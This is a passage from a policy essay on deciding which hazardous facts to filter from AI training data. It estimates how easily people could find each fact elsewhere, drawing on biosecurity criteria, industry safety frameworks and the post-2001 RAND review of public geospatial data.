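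The developer must then decide how many of the five facts to remove. The next table assumes that the model always supplies any fact it was trained on and that people have to find the others themselves.

| Facts removed | People who get all five | Benefit at a hazard of 100 | Added by the last removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 80% | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 64% | 36 | 16 |
| 3 | 51% | 49 | 13 |
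| 4 | 41% | 59 | 10 |
| 5 | 33% | 67 | 8 |

Each removal adds less benefit than the one before. If losing a fact means giving up 12 units of value, the developer should remove three and keep two. But if one of the five had a findability of only 0.1, removing that fact alone would cut success to 10 percent. A developer should therefore look for the fact that is hardest to find in a bundle before deleting several easy ones.

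All of this assumes that people know which five facts to look for. In the 1980s, the American information scientist Don Swanson described a case where they didn't. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have more viscous blood. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other, and no paper made the connection that fish oil might help these patients. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". Either fact was easy to find, but hardly anyone had a reason to look for both. If only a quarter of searchers know which five facts a repair needs, the findability of the bundle falls from 33 to about 8 percent. A model trained on all the relevant papers may suggest the combination to someone who would never have thought of it.

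Independence can also fail in ways that make a bundle easier to find, as with the handbook that contains all five facts. The page that gives one fact may also supply the search term for the next. Differences in skill have the same effect. If half of the searchers find each fact with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65, the average is still 0.8, but about 44 percent of people find all five. A shared time budget makes the bundle harder to find, since someone who had an hour for each fact in the test may have only an hour for all of them outside it. If a developer knows only that each fact has a findability of 0.8, the bundle's findability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It's safer to test the bundle as a single task, with one time budget and a backstory that doesn't list the pieces.

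### Availability in published criteria

The published criteria mostly sort information by subject and severity. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biology into three sets. It recommends that developers remove the most dangerous set from pretraining data and have models refuse questions about it from everyone except people testing the safeguards. Verified scientists could ask about the middle set, and anyone could ask about the rest. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 test prompts, and each prompt needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review.

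Each prompt's label records its subject, its risk set and the presumed skill of the person asking, but not how easily that person could find the answer elsewhere. The sets account for availability only by including "commonly known information" about risky topics in the harmless set. A request that relies on public sources can still belong to the top set. In one of that set's published examples, a user asks a model to gather public reports and build on them, which fits the argument about combining information. Because the sets consist of subjects, a developer that wanted to exempt easily found items would first have to divide each subject into specific questions.

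O'Brien and colleagues published the instructions for their labelling model with the list of hazardous categories blacked out. The visible instructions are to flag any document that matches at least one category, to flag borderline documents, and to lean towards flagging technical text about COVID. They contain no exemption for public material, but readers can't check whether the blacked-out part does.

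Company safety frameworks do mention availability, because they define dangerous capabilities by comparison with what people could already do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a shared threshold for biological threats in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The threshold depends on whether a model significantly enables non-experts "as compared to other baseline resources". The Forum acknowledges that "significant" is ambiguous and leaves developers to use their judgement.

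*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to apply such a comparison. For the biological part of the evaluation, an outside firm selected 120 prompts, and three specialists scored each answer blind. The model answered 78 of the prompts directly, and those answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The firm concluded that the model had a capability necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold. The specialists also scored safety, but none of the three scores measures how much of an answer a person could have found with a search engine.

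Vague thresholds are common in the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Outsiders could test a statement such as "F is at least 0.8 for a novice with four hours and an ordinary search engine." Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. The same could happen with a filter that exempts whatever rival models already provide.

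Marshall and colleagues tested how much rival models provide. Of 52 models, the one with the weakest safeguards answered 379 of the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets. Adding five more models raised the number answered only to 388. This suggests that one developer's filter may do little while permissive models remain available, though the test recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was right. Refusal rates also changed quickly, so an estimate of U that relies on such models can be out of date within weeks. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent.

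### The precedent of public maps

After the September 2001 attacks, US federal agencies withdrew some maps, aerial images and other geospatial data from their websites because the information might help attackers. *Mapping the Risks*, a 2004 RAND study, proposed reviewing such decisions by asking whether the data would be useful to an attacker, whether an attacker could get the same information elsewhere, and whether the security gained by restricting access would outweigh the loss to everyone else.

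RAND's researchers began with what attackers would need to know, then surveyed what federal agencies had published. They judged 6 percent of the federal sources they examined potentially useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1 percent both useful and unique. Nextgov's *Rand* (2004) gives the total as 629 data sets, so at most six passed both tests. Most of the useful sources failed the uniqueness test because there were many alternatives. According to RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), the researchers looked at more than 2,000 web pages and found over 300 nonfederal sources with similar information.

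A year later, the government turned this approach into formal guidance with the Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005), which gives agencies a series of yes-or-no questions. An agency may restrict data only if the data would help an attacker, the sensitive information is hard to observe and unavailable from open sources, and the security risk outweighs the public benefit. If removing or blurring the sensitive detail would solve the problem, the agency can do that and publish the rest. This resembles filtering a passage or a few tokens instead of a whole document.

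According to the guidelines, security advisers may overestimate the risk from geospatial data and are unlikely to consider the many alternative sources. Agencies should therefore show them what else is available before asking for their opinion. An agency also has to record the reasons for its decision so that it can review or defend it later.

A filter developer could copy those practices but should be careful with the uniqueness test. The Federal Geographic Data Committee defines open sources broadly enough to include material that has limited distribution or must be paid for. That definition is closer to "published" than to "findable", and the clock's service sheet would meet it even if the only copy were in a museum. The yes-or-no sequence also doesn't account for the size of the hazard once an agency finds another source. Under the rule H × (T − U) > C, a developer can still have reason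 to remove an easily found item if the hazard is large enough.

If an agency withdraws the only copy of a data set, nobody can find it there any more, but a document that a developer removes from its training data stays on the web. However, a model trained on that document can answer questions about it, which a map can't do. These differences make the precedent more useful as a procedure to follow than as evidence that only 1 percent of hazardous text needs filtering.

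Neither document settles what to do about bundles of data from different sources. RAND's study excluded sensitive information that someone might create by combining such data. The 2005 guidelines say that combined data may or may not be sensitive and tell agencies to assess it separately.

### Comparing the five methods

| Method | Unit measured | Likely direction of error | Repeatability | Cost | Shelf life |
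|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed searches by people | Share of searchers with a correct answer in time | Too low if people are poorly motivated or time is short; a badly matched proxy item can shift it either way | Moderate, with new searchers each time | About 90 people per item for a margin of ten points | Months, or until common search tools change |
| AI search agents | Share of runs that end in a correct answer | Too high for people without the agent; too low if refusals count as failures | High on saved pages, lower on the live web | From a few cents to a few dollars per success | Weeks to months, because models and search engines change |
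| Expert judgement | Estimated successes per 100 searchers | Usually too high for novices | Low if the question is vague, better with a precise question | Minutes per expert and item, plus the panel's preparation | As long as the recorded reasons still hold |
| Citation, indexing and copy counts | Links, ranks or copies per document | Either way | High on the same saved crawl | Very low per document | Until pages move or disappear |
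| Internet-only control arms | Share of people who complete a whole task | Too low for any single piece of information | Low, because few teams can afford a repeat | About $12,400 per participant in the Active Site trial | Years for work without AI, but much less if AI search is allowed |

The shelf lives are rough judgements, and any of them can end early because of a single event, such as a museum posting a readable version of the sheet.

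Some of these errors partly cancel. If a search agent succeeds in only 10 percent of runs and a panel of clockmakers, who tend to overestimate novices' success, also expects few to succeed, the item is probably hard for novices to find. If volunteers with little motivation and only half an hour still succeed 85 percent of the time, it is probably easy to find. If the agent succeeds in 90 percent of runs and the volunteers in 30 percent, the developer has to decide whether the people it worries about would use such an agent.

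### A sequence for building the filter

The best methods take too much work for any developer to use on every item, so it makes sense to start with the ones that take less. Suppose a filter for clock-repair text flags 400,000 documents, and grouping documents with the same facts leaves 2,000 items. The developer sets C/H for each type of item before seeing any findability estimates, so that nobody can adjust the values to get a preferred answer. It then counts the independent pages that give each fact, notes their language and whether they are behind paywalls, and checks where they rank for realistic queries. From these signals, the developer estimates a rough range for F for each item and compares it with the break-even point.

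The developer should next run searches for a sample of perhaps 150 items. Most should be items whose range includes the break-even point, because a search could change the decision on those. Some should be chosen at random from the items that look clearly easy or clearly hard to find. Without them, the developer would not discover if a whole class of "easy" items consisted of copies nobody can understand. At 40 runs per item and 50 cents per run, searching with an agent would cost $3,000.

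If volunteers and the agent search for the same 20 harmless proxy items, the developer can see how far the agent's success rate overstates or understates F for the searcher profile. The developer can then use the sampled results to correct the ranges for items that nobody searched for. If sampled items with ten independent pages have a findability of about 0.7, then 0.7 is a reasonable starting point for the other items with ten independent pages.

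Experts should review the disputed cases, such as an item the agent rarely finds even though it has many copies. They can also group items into bundles and check whether a page the agent accepted contains a usable answer. If an item remains undecided, the developer may be able to reduce C instead of measuring F more precisely. It could delete one passage instead of the whole article, or keep the text out of a public model but include it in one for verified scientists, as Marshall and colleagues recommend for their middle set.

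The record of each decision needs a date, the assumed searcher profile, the tools and the reasons. The 2005 guidelines required their own review within five years, but that is probably too long for web pages, since about a fifth of the pages Pew sampled from 2021 were gone within two years. A developer could re-test a random tenth of its items every six months, and re-test any item immediately if a new site publishes it or a major search tool changes.

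If a re-test shows that an exempted item has become hard to find, the model may already have been trained on it. The developer of a closed model can then add a refusal or another safeguard, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies people already have. Exemptions for open-weight models should therefore rely on a cautious estimate of how easy the item will be to find over the years people may use the model. If a filtered item becomes easier to find, the developer can restore it to the data for the next training run.

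### Secrecy and replication

This process produces a list of hazardous items ranked by how hard they are to find. Someone planning harm could use the list to identify which missing pieces are most worth looking for, and the search logs to find them, so the developer has to restrict access to both. Publishing only the exempted items is also risky, because a reader who knows the full range of candidates could see which ones were left out.

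Researchers already withhold such details. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one dangerous theme, which they identify only by a code in their results. They share their data on request with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. O'Brien and colleagues protect the same kind of information by blacking out categories.

Keeping the marking key private prevents outsiders from repeating the work. If one developer reports an average findability of 0.3 for its hazardous items and another reports 0.6, readers can't tell whether the searchers, the tools or the items differed. They also can't tell whether an exemption reflects a careful search or a wish to keep useful training data. A mistake in the key, such as a missing conversion table, could go uncorrected through several models because nobody outside the company sees the key.

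A developer can still publish the search procedure, the harmless proxy items and the full results for those items, so that another team can repeat the proxy searches exactly. That team could not check whether the proxies matched the hazardous items, so a small vetted team would have to do that. The developer could give the vetted team a random sample of the hazardous items without the original estimates, and publish only how often the team's decisions agreed with its own. Agreement on 44 of 50 items would show that the rule gives fairly consistent results without revealing what any item was.

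Letting outsiders see restricted material has some precedent, since Amazon gave its test prompts and its model's answers to outside assessors. But the few specialists who can get such access often have similar training, and two teams of specialists may both overestimate what a novice can find. The vetted team should therefore include people who fit the searcher profile for the proxy items, so that at least part of the comparison tests the estimates against what novices do.
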